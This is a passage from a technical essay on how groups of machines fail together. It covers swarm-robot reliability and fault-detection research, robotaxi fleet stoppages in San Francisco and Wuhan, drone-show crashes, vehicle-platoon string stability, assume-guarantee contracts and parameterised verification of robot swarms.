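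Winfield and Nembrini also proposed a simple reliability model:

reliability = (1 − p₁)^N − p₆^N

Here p₁ is the probability that a robot's motors fail while the rest of it works, and p₆ is the probability that it fails completely. The first term is the chance that no robot has become an anchor, and the second term, which is subtracted, is the chance that every robot has failed completely. A larger swarm makes the second term smaller but also makes an anchor more likely. If p₁ is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one anchor is 1 per cent for 10 robots, 10 per cent for 100, and 63 per cent for 1,000.

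With this p₁ and a p₆ of 10 per cent, the best size is between three and four robots, which is too few for the group behaviours the swarm is supposed to produce. Winfield and Nembrini attached a "health warning" to this result. The model treats a single anchor as a complete failure, although in some of their simulations the swarm pulled free.

### How long a swarm takes to break free

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield measured the effect of an anchor using ten real e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. The swarm had to move towards an infrared beacon. Each robot flashed infrared light, and any robot that had gone 2.5 seconds without having to avoid another turned towards the flashes around it, which kept the group together. Robots that could detect the beacon kept slightly further from their neighbours than those whose view of it was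 blocked by other robots, and this difference pushed the group forward. The group needed at least five robots to move towards the beacon at all.

The researchers then disabled one or two robots and timed how long the rest took to get away from them, which they called the self-repair time. They ran each case ten times.

| Fault | Average self-repair time |
|---|---|
| None (time to leave a point behind at normal speed) | 328 s |
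| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with failed motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots with failed motors only | 1,279 s, with only six of ten swarms reaching the beacon |

A robot with failed motors kept flashing, so its neighbours kept turning back towards it. When two robots had failed motors, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with them, even in successful runs.

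### The size at which repair falls behind

Bjerknes and Winfield built these times into a reliability model. It treats the swarm as a k-out-of-N system, meaning that at least k of its N robots must work. If each robot still works after a time t with probability q, then

reliability = sum, for i from k to N, of C(N, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)^(N−i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. The probability q is e^(−t/M), and M is the average time before a robot fails. They set M at eight hours, which Carlson and colleagues had found by tracking 13 robots over two years.

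Two anchors among ten robots had stopped four swarms out of ten, so Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a swarm can free itself only if at most a tenth of its robots have failed. They set k, the number of working robots needed, at 0.9N. Adding robots would always help if five working robots were enough at any swarm size, but under this assumption the number needed grows with the swarm.

A larger swarm also takes longer to break free. Its width grows with √N, so it has further to go, and its speed falls with 1/√N. Dividing the distance by the speed gives a time proportional to N. One anchor in a swarm of ten took 879 seconds to leave behind, so the self-repair time is about 88 seconds multiplied by N. More robots fail during this longer time, as the model's results show:

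| Robots | Self-repair time | Failures expected in that time | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 min | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 60 | 88 min | 10 | 6 | 0.11 |

Repair becomes too slow to keep up with failures at about 35 robots, when a tenth of the swarm can be expected to fail before the swarm escapes from the first anchor. If the robots ran for 24 hours between failures instead of eight, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 would have 70 robots instead of 20.

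The exact numbers are not very reliable. The model treats every failure as the worst kind, but some robots would stop working entirely and do much less harm, so the real limit may be higher. Bjerknes and Winfield also suspected that their e-pucks failed more often than once in eight hours, which would lower it. The 10 per cent threshold comes only from swarms of ten. The argument that repair slows down as failures become more frequent is stronger, at least for swarms that must move as a group. Bjerknes and Winfield add that a single counterexample refutes the general claim that swarms are robust and scalable.

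### Detecting a fault in a neighbour

If adding robots does not help, the swarm has to find its faulty members and stop responding to them. Bjerknes and Winfield compare this to an immune system. An obvious method is a heartbeat, a signal each robot sends at regular intervals so that the others notice when it stops. Christensen and colleagues used synchronised flashes, inspired by fireflies, to detect failed robots so that working ones could remove them. But *Bugs with Features* (Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka, 2025) points out that a heartbeat can miss a robot that cannot move but keeps broadcasting, which is the fault that anchors a swarm.

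Robots can instead check one another's behaviour. In *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016), each robot uses an internal model to simulate what its neighbours should do next and treats a large deviation as a sign of a fault. Shefi and colleagues note that small differences between the simulation and reality build up even when nothing is wrong, so the robots must regularly correct their models with fresh observations or messages. Other researchers have robots compare their neighbours' behaviour with that of the rest of the group. This could miss a common-cause failure, because a fault that most of the robots share would look normal.

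A moving robot that relies on cameras also cannot tell how fast a neighbour is moving unless it knows its own motion precisely, because everything it sees shifts as it moves. Shefi and colleagues borrowed a solution from locusts, which alternate between walking and pausing. Each of their robots stops from time to time, watches which neighbours are moving, and avoids the stationary ones when it sets off again.

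A healthy robot looks broken while it pauses. Short pauses reduce this problem, but the robots must stop often enough to notice new faults. The robots also respond to suspected faults partly at random, so that one wrong judgement does less damage. In physics-based simulations, the method kept the healthy robots moving in the same direction despite severe faults, but it has not yet been shown to work on real robots.

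Faults that come and go are harder to catch, because a robot may pass a check and fail a minute later. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) proposes that robots compare information received along different network paths. Once a fault is found, the group must also reorganise. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), real robots replaced a member that had failed permanently. When no replacement was available, they continued the mission with the remaining robots.

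### Why a dead robot can do less harm than a half-working one

A robot that fails completely stops signalling, and its neighbours' ordinary rules can handle that, but a robot with failed motors still sends the signal that the others use to stay together. Their rule works only if every robot sending the signal can move with them. Unless the designers have added a way to handle robots that can't, the attraction that keeps the swarm together also holds the healthy robots to the broken one.

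The harm a faulty robot does to a swarm depends on how closely the others rely on its signal. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) tested swarms of 5, 10 and 20 robots in which 20 to 60 per cent had motor or sensor faults. In open space, motor failures could severely impede the affected robots but had little or no effect on the others. The swarm performed worse when too few working robots remained for the task, or when other robots depended on one that had failed.

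A silent robot is also harmless only if the others can get around it, and one that breaks down in a narrow passage can block the whole swarm. In *Anticipating Degradation*, however, some failures helped, because robots that broke down outside the corridors reduced the traffic inside them.

Crowding also makes it harder to identify a robot whose motors have failed but which still transmits, because a healthy robot waiting in a jam also stands still and keeps transmitting. If its neighbours judge it only by its movement, they may start to avoid a healthy robot that would have moved as soon as the way was clear.

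## What has gone wrong in fleets already in service?

An outside observer can't easily tell why a robotaxi has stopped, just as with a robot in a swarm. The car may be broken, waiting for instructions or stuck behind another car. Waymo's driverless cars stopped in varying numbers in San Francisco during a blackout in December 2025, after fireworks in July 2026 and in a flood that November. At least 100 cars operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan in March 2026. Of these incidents, only the blackout has left enough evidence to identify an interaction failure.

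### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply before moving. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explained that the assistant can advise the car on the safest action but does not take control of it.

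Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But their requests for confirmation spiked, which created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars handled them for several hours without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm. It did not explain in the filing why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed.

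Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The commission counts stops that last two minutes or more and in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, and these cars made 1,593 of them. In over 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

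At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters found cars in their way at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. A Mission District resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his home and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

### How a queue can stop a fleet

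An example with invented figures shows how quickly such a backlog can form. A company has 800 cars on the road and 40 remote assistants, who each take two minutes to handle a request, so together they can answer 1,200 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request an hour. That keeps about 27 assistants busy, so cars rarely have to wait.

Then the traffic lights fail, and each car starts sending six requests an hour. The fleet now makes 4,800 requests an hour, 3,600 more than the assistants can answer. The company would need 160 assistants to keep up.

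The queue cannot keep growing at that rate, because a waiting car makes no new requests. A car that asks six times an hour drives for 10 minutes between requests, and the assistants release 20 cars a minute. Once the queue settles, 20 × 10 = 200 cars are moving, 40 are getting an answer and 560 are waiting. A typical car drives for 10 minutes, waits for 28 and spends 2 with an assistant. Nearly half the fleet would be stopped ten minutes after the surge began, and about 70 per cent after half an hour.

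With the same 40 assistants and the same rate of requests, fleets of other sizes would do as follows, ignoring random variation:

| Cars in the fleet | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Average wait for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 167 | 33 | Almost none |
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 8 min |
| 800 | 200 | 600 | 28 min |
| 1,600 | 200 | 1,400 | 68 min |

Above 240 cars, each car the company adds means one more stopped car. A procedure can therefore work well in a small fleet and fail in a larger one with the same cars. This fits Waymo's own explanation that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to its present scale.

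The real backlog was probably much milder than the one in the example, since 1,593 long stops are only about two per car over 11 hours. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation with real figures. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote assistants it had relative to the size of its fleet, though The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing that it had about 70, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

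### Was the blackout an interaction failure?

A lone Waymo car in the same blackout would have had all the assistants to itself, so it would have received an answer and driven on. The backlog therefore passes the separation test. The harm also appeared at the group level, and the cars seem to have met their specification, because Waymo had designed them to wait for an answer. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

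The cars affected each other through the remote-assistance queue, because each request lengthened the wait for every car behind it. Koopman's description suggests the objection that the remote-assistance centre was simply too small, so the fault lay there and not in any interaction between the cars. That describes the staffing fairly, but it leaves out the delays the cars caused each other.

Some of the stopped cars also blocked others. Smith points out that a company may have to free certain cars before others to clear such a jam. This is difficult if its system treats each car as independent. Suppose five cars are stopped in a line and the front car's request is last in the queue. No car can move until staff answer that request. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith also suspected that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage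 alone would explain.

During the blackout, the dark signals were the common cause of the extra requests, but the shared queue and the blocked junctions turned those requests into a jam.

Waymo's remedies aim to reduce the number of requests and speed up the company's reaction. Waymo says a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, and a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that cars there no longer need to ask about dark signals. In the example, returning to one request an hour would clear the queue without new staff. However, a message to the whole fleet could become a new common cause of failure, because every car would act on it even if it was wrong.

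Another remedy would be for a car to leave the traffic lane before it waits. A long queue would then delay passengers but not block the street. Smith has said that a car that just pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably does not deserve the label Level 4, the industry's term for cars that need no human driver to take over.

### Wuhan

At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, Wuhan police began receiving reports that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were involved. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out in heavy traffic, and local media reported that some spent nearly two hours in their cars. The police called it a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt. They were still investigating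 the cause as of 1 April, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) gives the best clues to what the vague term "system failure" meant. One passenger, whose car had stopped on an elevated ring road, heard an automated message about half an hour later that gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought that the link between the cars and the company's central system had probably broken down, and that the driving software itself had not failed.

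If Zhu is right, this was a common-cause failure. An Apollo Go car operating alone in Wuhan would have lost the same link and stopped in the same way, so the event would fail the separation test. This is the most likely explanation, but the only evidence for it is one automated message and one expert's inference. If the central system instead failed because too many cars were sending it data at once, the event would pass the test, since a single car could not have overloaded the system.

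A queue of calls may have slowed the rescue, even if the stoppage itself did not involve a queue. The passenger on the ring road called customer service repeatedly and got no answer. His car moved off the main carriageway only after its emergency system responded. Passengers in a hundred stranded cars calling the same helpline could create a backlog like the one in San Francisco, although Baidu has not said how many people were answering calls.

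Zhu said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside instead of stopping in traffic. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of them. A shared cause can stop a whole fleet at once, but the damage also depends on how each car responds when it loses contact, and engineers can test that response with one car.

### Fireworks and floods

After the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlocked traffic. Several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them away, according to local news cited in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). One resident was stuck in traffic for two hours.

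The batteries could have gone flat without any interaction between robotaxis, because any electric car with little charge left can run out in a jam of several hours. Interaction would have contributed if Waymo's cars had blocked one another and so prolonged the jam, but the reports of stalled and towed cars do not show which vehicles were blocking which. That evening, at least two Waymos also drove over lit fireworks, and one caught fire. This was a failure of individual cars that testing a single car with a lit firework could have revealed.

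On 18 November 2026, a Waymo stopped in front of floodwater that was coming out of manholes on Oak Street and had covered two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car blocked one of the few lanes still passable. Other drivers had to go through deeper water to get round it, according to the San Francisco Chronicle, quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

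That car would have stopped there if it had been the only robotaxi in the city. Another pulled over about ten times during a 90-minute trip across town because it kept meeting flooded streets. Both cases involve a limit of the individual car, which the rain exposed in many places at once. A third rider's car stopped at a junction on Fell Street, and three remote specialists took half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane. She described false starts, so at least part of the delay came from the difficulty of the task rather than a queue.

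Waymo stopped its Bay Area service that day (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026), but the Chronicle wrote that stalled robotaxis were already clogging the streets by then. The company acted earlier for the next storm, agreeing to pause its San Francisco service from Monday 23 November, ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides, according to St. Clair's *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026). In the same month, the state had ordered Waymo's cars off California's freeways after encounters with construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

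Pausing the service early works against all these failures, whatever their cause, because it takes the cars off the road before they can stop there. But it also leaves the city without the service while the weather is bad.

### Drones that fell together

Accidents at drone shows are better documented because official investigators examine some of them. In these shows, hundreds of small lighted drones fly planned routes to form pictures in the sky. On 14 July 2023, an operator in Melbourne launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour and lost 427 of them in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau explained the accident in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* (2025).

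The manufacturer's wind limit for the drones was 8 metres per second. Thirteen minutes before the launch, the crew measured 7 on the ground, and the pilot in command knew it was probably windier higher up. Twenty seconds after the launch command, the wind was 9.9 and 85 drones were reporting errors. As the swarm moved out over the harbour, the wind rose to 18.5. The control screen displayed these speeds but gave no alarm, and neither pilot knew the wind display existed.

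Drones from the upper layers fell onto drones in the lower layers. The pilot ordered the swarm to hold its position. The wind was too strong for the motors to both hold position and keep the drones in the air, so most of the drones came down in the water.

The wind was a common cause, and a drone flying alone would have met it too. ATSB considered it highly likely that a single test drone, sent up beforehand, would have shown that the conditions were unsuitable. The operator has since introduced such test flights. The Waymo backlog was different, because sending one car into the blackout would not have revealed the problem.

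The collisions did require a group, although the drones were not responding to each other. They had no sensors for avoiding one another and relied on each drone keeping to its planned position and timing, with gaps of about 1.5 metres. The control station gave a warning only when a drone was more than 0.8 metres out of place, so two neighbours could drift together and collide before either triggered one.

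The swarm also lacked a safe way to stop. A single drone in trouble can fly back to the launch site, but according to the ATSB, ordering all 500 back at once would probably have caused many collisions, so crews preferred to use that command for one drone or a small group. Waymo had a milder version of this problem during the blackout. It told its cars to park, then brought them back to the depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion.

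In Orlando on 21 December 2024, a falling drone struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a show of about 500 drones over Lake Eola. The crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly, shifted position and height as they moved into the first picture, and collided. The pilot let the remaining drones finish the show because he judged that pausing it and recovering them would be more dangerous.

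The operator also found that the whole show was rotated by 7 degrees, which brought the safety fence programmed into the drones too close to the audience. A 7-degree rotation moves a point 50 metres from the centre by about 6 metres. Rotation does not change the distances between drones within a picture, so the missing file seems the more likely cause of the collisions, but the NTSB had not yet determined a cause.

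The Orlando drone collisions fit better as a common-cause failure than as an interaction failure. The error lay in the shared preparation of the show, and someone could have found it by checking the files before take-off. The case still nearly meets the test for an interaction failure. As far as the preliminary findings show, each drone followed the instructions it had, and a drone flying alone would have had nothing to collide with.

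The cause of a third accident is still unclear. On 25 May 2026, 89 drones fell during a show at Sydney Harbour. ATSB (2026) opened an investigation and expected to finish it in the last quarter of the year. The operator, Skymagic, said the radio environment changed after take-off, which made some drones' position estimates unreliable and triggered their automatic landing procedure. Nelson (2026), in *Earth-Bound*, calls this a cascading failure, as does a witness. If Skymagic is right, it was not strictly a cascade, because each drone reacted to the same radio problem and none had to react to another's fall.

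### A collision without an explanation

On 16 July 2021, three robots crashed into each other on the storage grid at the online supermarket Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, and started a fire. *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* (Bateman, 2021) reports that about 100 firefighters attended. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) reported no injuries and damage to less than 1 per cent of the grid. The site was working again two days later.

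A collision between three robots caused the fire, but Ocado's statement does not explain why they collided. One robot may have had a broken wheel or sensor, the control software may have sent two robots to the same place, or all three may have followed their rules and still collided. Only the last would be an interaction failure.

### What incident records leave out

The explanation for an incident often comes from the company whose machines were involved. In the first days after the San Francisco blackout, experts quoted by Axios suspected that the cars had lost their mobile phone connection to the remote assistants. That would have been a common-cause failure like the one Zhu suspects in Wuhan. Waymo then reported a backlog, which would make the incident mostly an interaction failure. The company's figures support its account, since they show that most of the stopped cars eventually drove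 on, but no outside investigator has checked them as the ATSB checked the evidence from Melbourne.

The ATSB compared an audio and video recording of the control screen with security camera footage to rule out the possibility that someone had fed the drones false positions. But it relied on the manufacturer to analyse the drones' flight data.

Companies also choose what to disclose. In early January 2026, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo would not provide these figures. At a hearing on 9 January, the company claimed that its data on stops was confidential, but it voluntarily released the figures three weeks later. Waymo said the release did not waive its claim to keep the same kind of data in its quarterly reports confidential. In March, its representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors how long the disabled cars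 had obstructed traffic.

SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, and the Chronicle wrote that 1,600 had. But only 829 cars had been in the area, and Waymo had about 1,000 in the whole city, so both seem to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. The number of stops is also a rough measure, because it includes waits behind other vehicles and at congested merges. Waymo objects that nobody can tell whether a car needed help without reviewing each case.

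Most reports also lack a denominator, the total against which to compare the failures. For the blackout, a useful comparison would be how many such stops the same cars make on an ordinary Saturday. For 4 July, "dozens" of stalled cars could be a small or a large share of those near the bridge. The Wuhan fleet had over 1,000 cars, according to a summary on Caixin Global's website, but the summary is AI-generated and the figure dates from late 2024. Storms and power cuts in which a fleet kept moving rarely make the news, so nobody can calculate how often such events cause a fleet to fail.

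It is equally hard to tell how much of the harm the robotaxis caused. Waymo attributed the gridlock in San Francisco mainly to the scale of the outage and the dead traffic lights. That is plausible, since drivers would have queued at dark junctions anyway, but the explanation also favors the company. A fair estimate would have to compare that evening with one when the same lights failed and no robotaxis were on the road.

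Incident databases do not fill these gaps. OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan*, an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, has text marked as AI-generated. It attributes the harm to a malfunction of the AI system, which is less specific than Zhu's explanation and may be wrong if the fault was in the network. A count of interaction failures in such a database would mostly reflect how news reports were worded.

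### Safe cars that block a street

None of these incidents shows that robotaxis crash more often than human drivers. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo's data, its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. The article also describes a CNN investigation that found new problems, including disruptions to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

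Both findings can be true, because a crash rate per mile hardly reflects an event like the blackout. An ambulance arriving 40 minutes late doesn't count as a crash, and the evening added very few miles. If all 829 cars had driven at 10 miles per hour for the full 11 hours, they would have covered about 91,000 miles, less than a thousandth of the 100 million Waymo reported for its driverless cars overall.

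Even a rate that included long stops would not show how many happened at the same time. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance in a year and each has 1,000 long stops. One fleet's stops are spread over the year, at about three a day, while the other's all happen on one evening in the same few districts. Both fleets have the same rate per mile, but a fire engine can usually drive round a single stopped car, and it may not get through a district with hundreds of them. To tell these fleets apart, a city would need to know how many cars were blocking traffic at once, where, and for how long.

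## Can tests of one member prove that a group is safe?

Sometimes they can. Suppose each car in a line responds only to the car directly ahead, and a two-car test shows that swings in the follower's speed are at most 0.95 times as large as the leader's at every frequency. This ratio is the follower's gain, and the gain of the whole line is the product of the individual gains. A swing in speed therefore shrinks to at most 60 per cent of its original size after ten cars and 8 per cent after fifty. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, cars from different makers can join the line in any order, and each maker can test its own model without access to the others.

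By this argument, a regulator cannot accept a gain even slightly above 1. With a gain of 1.05, fifty cars could multiply a swing in speed by about 11. When the lead car slows by 5 mph, a follower with a gain of 1.05 slows by 5.25 mph and one with a gain of 0.95 slows by 4.75 mph, so whether a car passes depends on a difference of half a mile per hour.

### What the multiplication requires

Each test has to measure the same signal, such as speed, in a car's input and output, because one car's output is the next car's input. A line of cars that passes the test for speed may still fail it for gaps. In a slow oscillation, a car's gap varies by roughly its headway times the swing in its speed. If a car with a headway of 2 seconds follows one with a headway of 1 second, its gap can vary almost twice as much as the lead car's, even though its speed varies slightly less.

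The product also describes only a disturbance that enters at the front. Wind and slopes push every car, and their effects add up. Suppose the disturbances on a car itself add at most b to its error, and the car passes on at most a fraction D of the error ahead. The error of any car is then at most

b (1 + D + D² + …) = b / (1 − D)

which does not depend on the number of cars. *Robust Lateral String Stability and Error Attenuation for Heterogeneous Vehicle Platoons* uses a sum of this kind to limit steering errors in mixed platoons. The limit is 10b if D is 0.9 and 100b if D is 0.99. If D is 1, there is no limit.

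Speed control is an example of this last case. A car that responds only to the car ahead must eventually match any lasting change in speed, so its gain at frequency zero is exactly 1. The opening example is therefore slightly idealised. A gain of 1 stops a single disturbance from growing, but slow disturbances on many cars can still add up. By the impossibility theorem, a linear controller that keeps a fixed gap cannot stop even a single disturbance from growing. Broadcasting the leader's position removes this restriction. In the example of Seiler and colleagues, the platoon's gain from disturbances to gap errors is then at most about five times that of a single car, for any number of cars.

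A gain measured in gentle driving may not hold under hard braking, when cars reach the limits of their brakes. Cars can also collide even when swings shrink from one car to the next, so *Adaptive Control of Heterogeneous Platoons with Guaranteed Collision Avoidance* (2025) treats string stability and external positivity as separate properties. External positivity means that an input that is never negative cannot produce a negative gap.

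Influence must also travel in only one direction. Suppose, in a hypothetical row of agents, that each agent's deviation at every step is 0.6 times the sum of its neighbours' previous deviations. In a test with one partner, the gain is 0.6, safely below 1. Any deviation dies out in rows of two, three or four agents, but in a row of five it eventually grows by about 4 per cent per step, because the agents pass it back and forth faster than it fades.

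Platoons in which cars respond to both neighbours can have a similar limit. *Disturbance scaling in bidirectional vehicle platoons with different asymmetry* (2016) calculates maximum stable lengths from a single car to more than ten, depending on the settings. It conjectures that, for a range of settings, every platoon above some length is unstable. *Scaling in bidirectional platoons with dynamic controllers and proportional asymmetry* (Herman, Martinec and colleagues, 2014) identifies conditions under which the gain grows exponentially with distance along the line.

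A group can also be safe when its members fail the test. Suppose model A has a gain of 1.1 for slow swings and 0.8 for fast ones, and model B has the reverse. One car of each model together have a combined gain of 0.88 for both kinds of swing, but ten cars of model A multiply slow swings by 2.6. *Exploiting Heterogeneity in the Decentralised Control of Platoons* (2024) proves that deliberately different controllers can avoid the exponential growth that identical ones cause. A certifier who relied on this effect would have to approve the mix of models as well as each model.

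### Promises between neighbours

Many requirements, such as keeping a doorway clear, have nothing to do with gain. Assume-guarantee reasoning covers some of them. Engineers write a contract for each agent, which guarantees certain behaviour as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions. If every agent keeps its contract and its neighbours' guarantees satisfy its assumptions, the engineers can draw conclusions about the group without testing it.

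*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) uses such contracts to prove a safety requirement for two automated cars. *Contract Composition for Dynamical Control Systems* (2022) applies the method to a longer line of cars. The leader keeps to a speed limit. Each follower's contract assumes that the car ahead obeys a simple law of motion, and guarantees that the follower will keep its headway and obey the same law. The method then divides each car's contract between its controller and its mechanics. *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (2021) checks a similar division for a follower with a two-second headway. It solves three optimisation problems to show that separate teams could build the two parts and the car would still keep its contract.

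Writing the contracts down can reveal amplification before any road test. Suppose each car's contract assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared, and guarantees that the car itself brakes at no more than 6.3. The first follower's guarantee then allows harder braking than the second follower's contract assumes, so the proof can't be extended past the first follower.

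Circular promises are harder to handle. *ScenicProver* (2025), a verification framework, defines a contract as satisfied if its assumption implies its guarantee, so an agent whose assumption is false satisfies its contract whatever it does. If each driver at the four-way crossing promises to go once the car on the right has gone, all four cars stand still without anyone breaking a promise.

Guarantees that depend on each other can still prove that nothing bad happens, as long as each depends only on past behavior. Suppose two robots start at a safe distance, and each guarantees to stay within its share of a closing-speed limit for the next moment, provided that the other has done so until now. Neither can be the first to exceed its share, so neither ever does. The same argument can't prove that the robots will make progress, because they would also meet these guarantees by standing still.

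Contracts can also depend on the size of the group. In the earlier example of remote assistants, the centre could promise prompt answers to at most 1,200 requests an hour. A larger fleet may exceed that limit, and then a car whose contract assumes a prompt answer can no longer rely on getting one.

For components that rely on machine learning, a full proof is often impractical. *ScenicProver* lets engineers work instead with the probability that a simulated run satisfies the contract. Small chances of failure add up across a group. If each of 100 agents independently satisfies its contract with a probability of 99 per cent, the chance that all of them do is only 37 per cent.

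### Proofs for every group size

Model checking needs less human ingenuity, because a program explores every state that a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a requirement. But the number of states grows quickly with the size of the group. Three robots with five states each have up to 125 combined states, and ten have up to about 9.8 million. Showing that ten robots meet a requirement also doesn't prove that eleven will.

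Parameterised verification means checking whether a requirement holds for every possible number of members. Apt and Kozen showed in 1986 that no algorithm can do this for every design, even if each member is a simple machine with a finite number of states. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, outlines the usual proof, which uses a two-counter machine, a primitive computer that can run any program by raising, lowering and testing two numbers. A group of n + 1 simple members can imitate n steps of this machine. One member keeps track of the program, and the other n together store the two numbers. A method that could always determine whether a group of some size reaches a given state could therefore determine whether any given program eventually stops, which Turing proved impossible.

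Under this construction, a large group can fail in a way that no test on smaller groups would reveal. For example, if a program stops after exactly a million steps, and stopping counts as the failure, then groups of up to a million members never fail, but a group of 1,000,001 can.

Many particular designs still have proofs. Much depends on how the members communicate, as these results from Bloem and colleagues show:

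| How members interact | What a program can settle for every group size |
|---|---|
| They pass a token without content round a ring | Many requirements, by checking rings of 2 to 5 members, depending on the requirement |
| They pass a token that carries a value round a ring | No general method |
| Each can detect whether any other is in a given state | Many requirements, by checking groups up to the number of states per member plus two |
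| They exchange messages in pairs | Safety and liveness |
| One broadcasts to all the others | Safety, but not liveness in general |

Newer methods extend what a program can check. In *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems*, Bertrand and Ghorpade (2026) studied algorithms that can run for an unlimited number of rounds. They proved that checking these algorithms is undecidable in general, even for simple requirements, but they translated the problem exactly into a form that existing tools can work on. In *Symmetric Proofs of Parameterized Programs*, Cheng and Farzan (2026) reuse one argument wherever members have the same kind of neighbourhood.

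### Cutoffs

In the ring and detection cases, the largest group that engineers need to check is called a cutoff. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) define a class of systems whose cutoff is the number of agents that the requirement mentions. In their example, robots with faulty position sensors run along separate tracks and must stop in a target zone. Their program needed to check only two robots to prove that a stopped robot can be sure any other robot is also in the zone, which took less than 0.1 seconds. A direct check of 90 robots had not finished building its model after an hour.

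The proof works because any additional robot can copy the first one without disturbing the rest. Deadlocks and jams occur when robots get in each other's way, so engineers can't assume such a small cutoff for those failures.

In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) examined the alpha algorithm, which is supposed to keep a swarm together. A robot that loses contact with the others turns round, and when it regains contact, it turns left or right at random. The requirement was that every robot keeps regaining contact.

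Two robots meet this requirement. If they separate, both lose contact, turn round and meet again. With three robots, two may set off east and one west. The pair stay in contact and keep going. The third turns round and follows them at the same speed, so it never catches up. The program found three was a cutoff, which means the requirement also fails for every larger swarm.

Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes, while a direct check of seven robots ran out of time. The model used a grid of 25 squares and had no collision avoidance, so it was far simpler than a real swarm. Some designs have no cutoff, and the search for one may then never end. *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026) notes that even when a cutoff exists, a group of that size may be too large to check. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, considers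 the further complication of agents that join and leave during operation.

### When more sensors make a swarm less accurate

Many swarm algorithms involve chance, so the useful question is how likely they are to fail. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano model robots that move along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some robots have sensors with an error of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 units, each equally likely. A robot with a sensor stops when the reading is 20 or more, and signals the robots without sensors to stop too.

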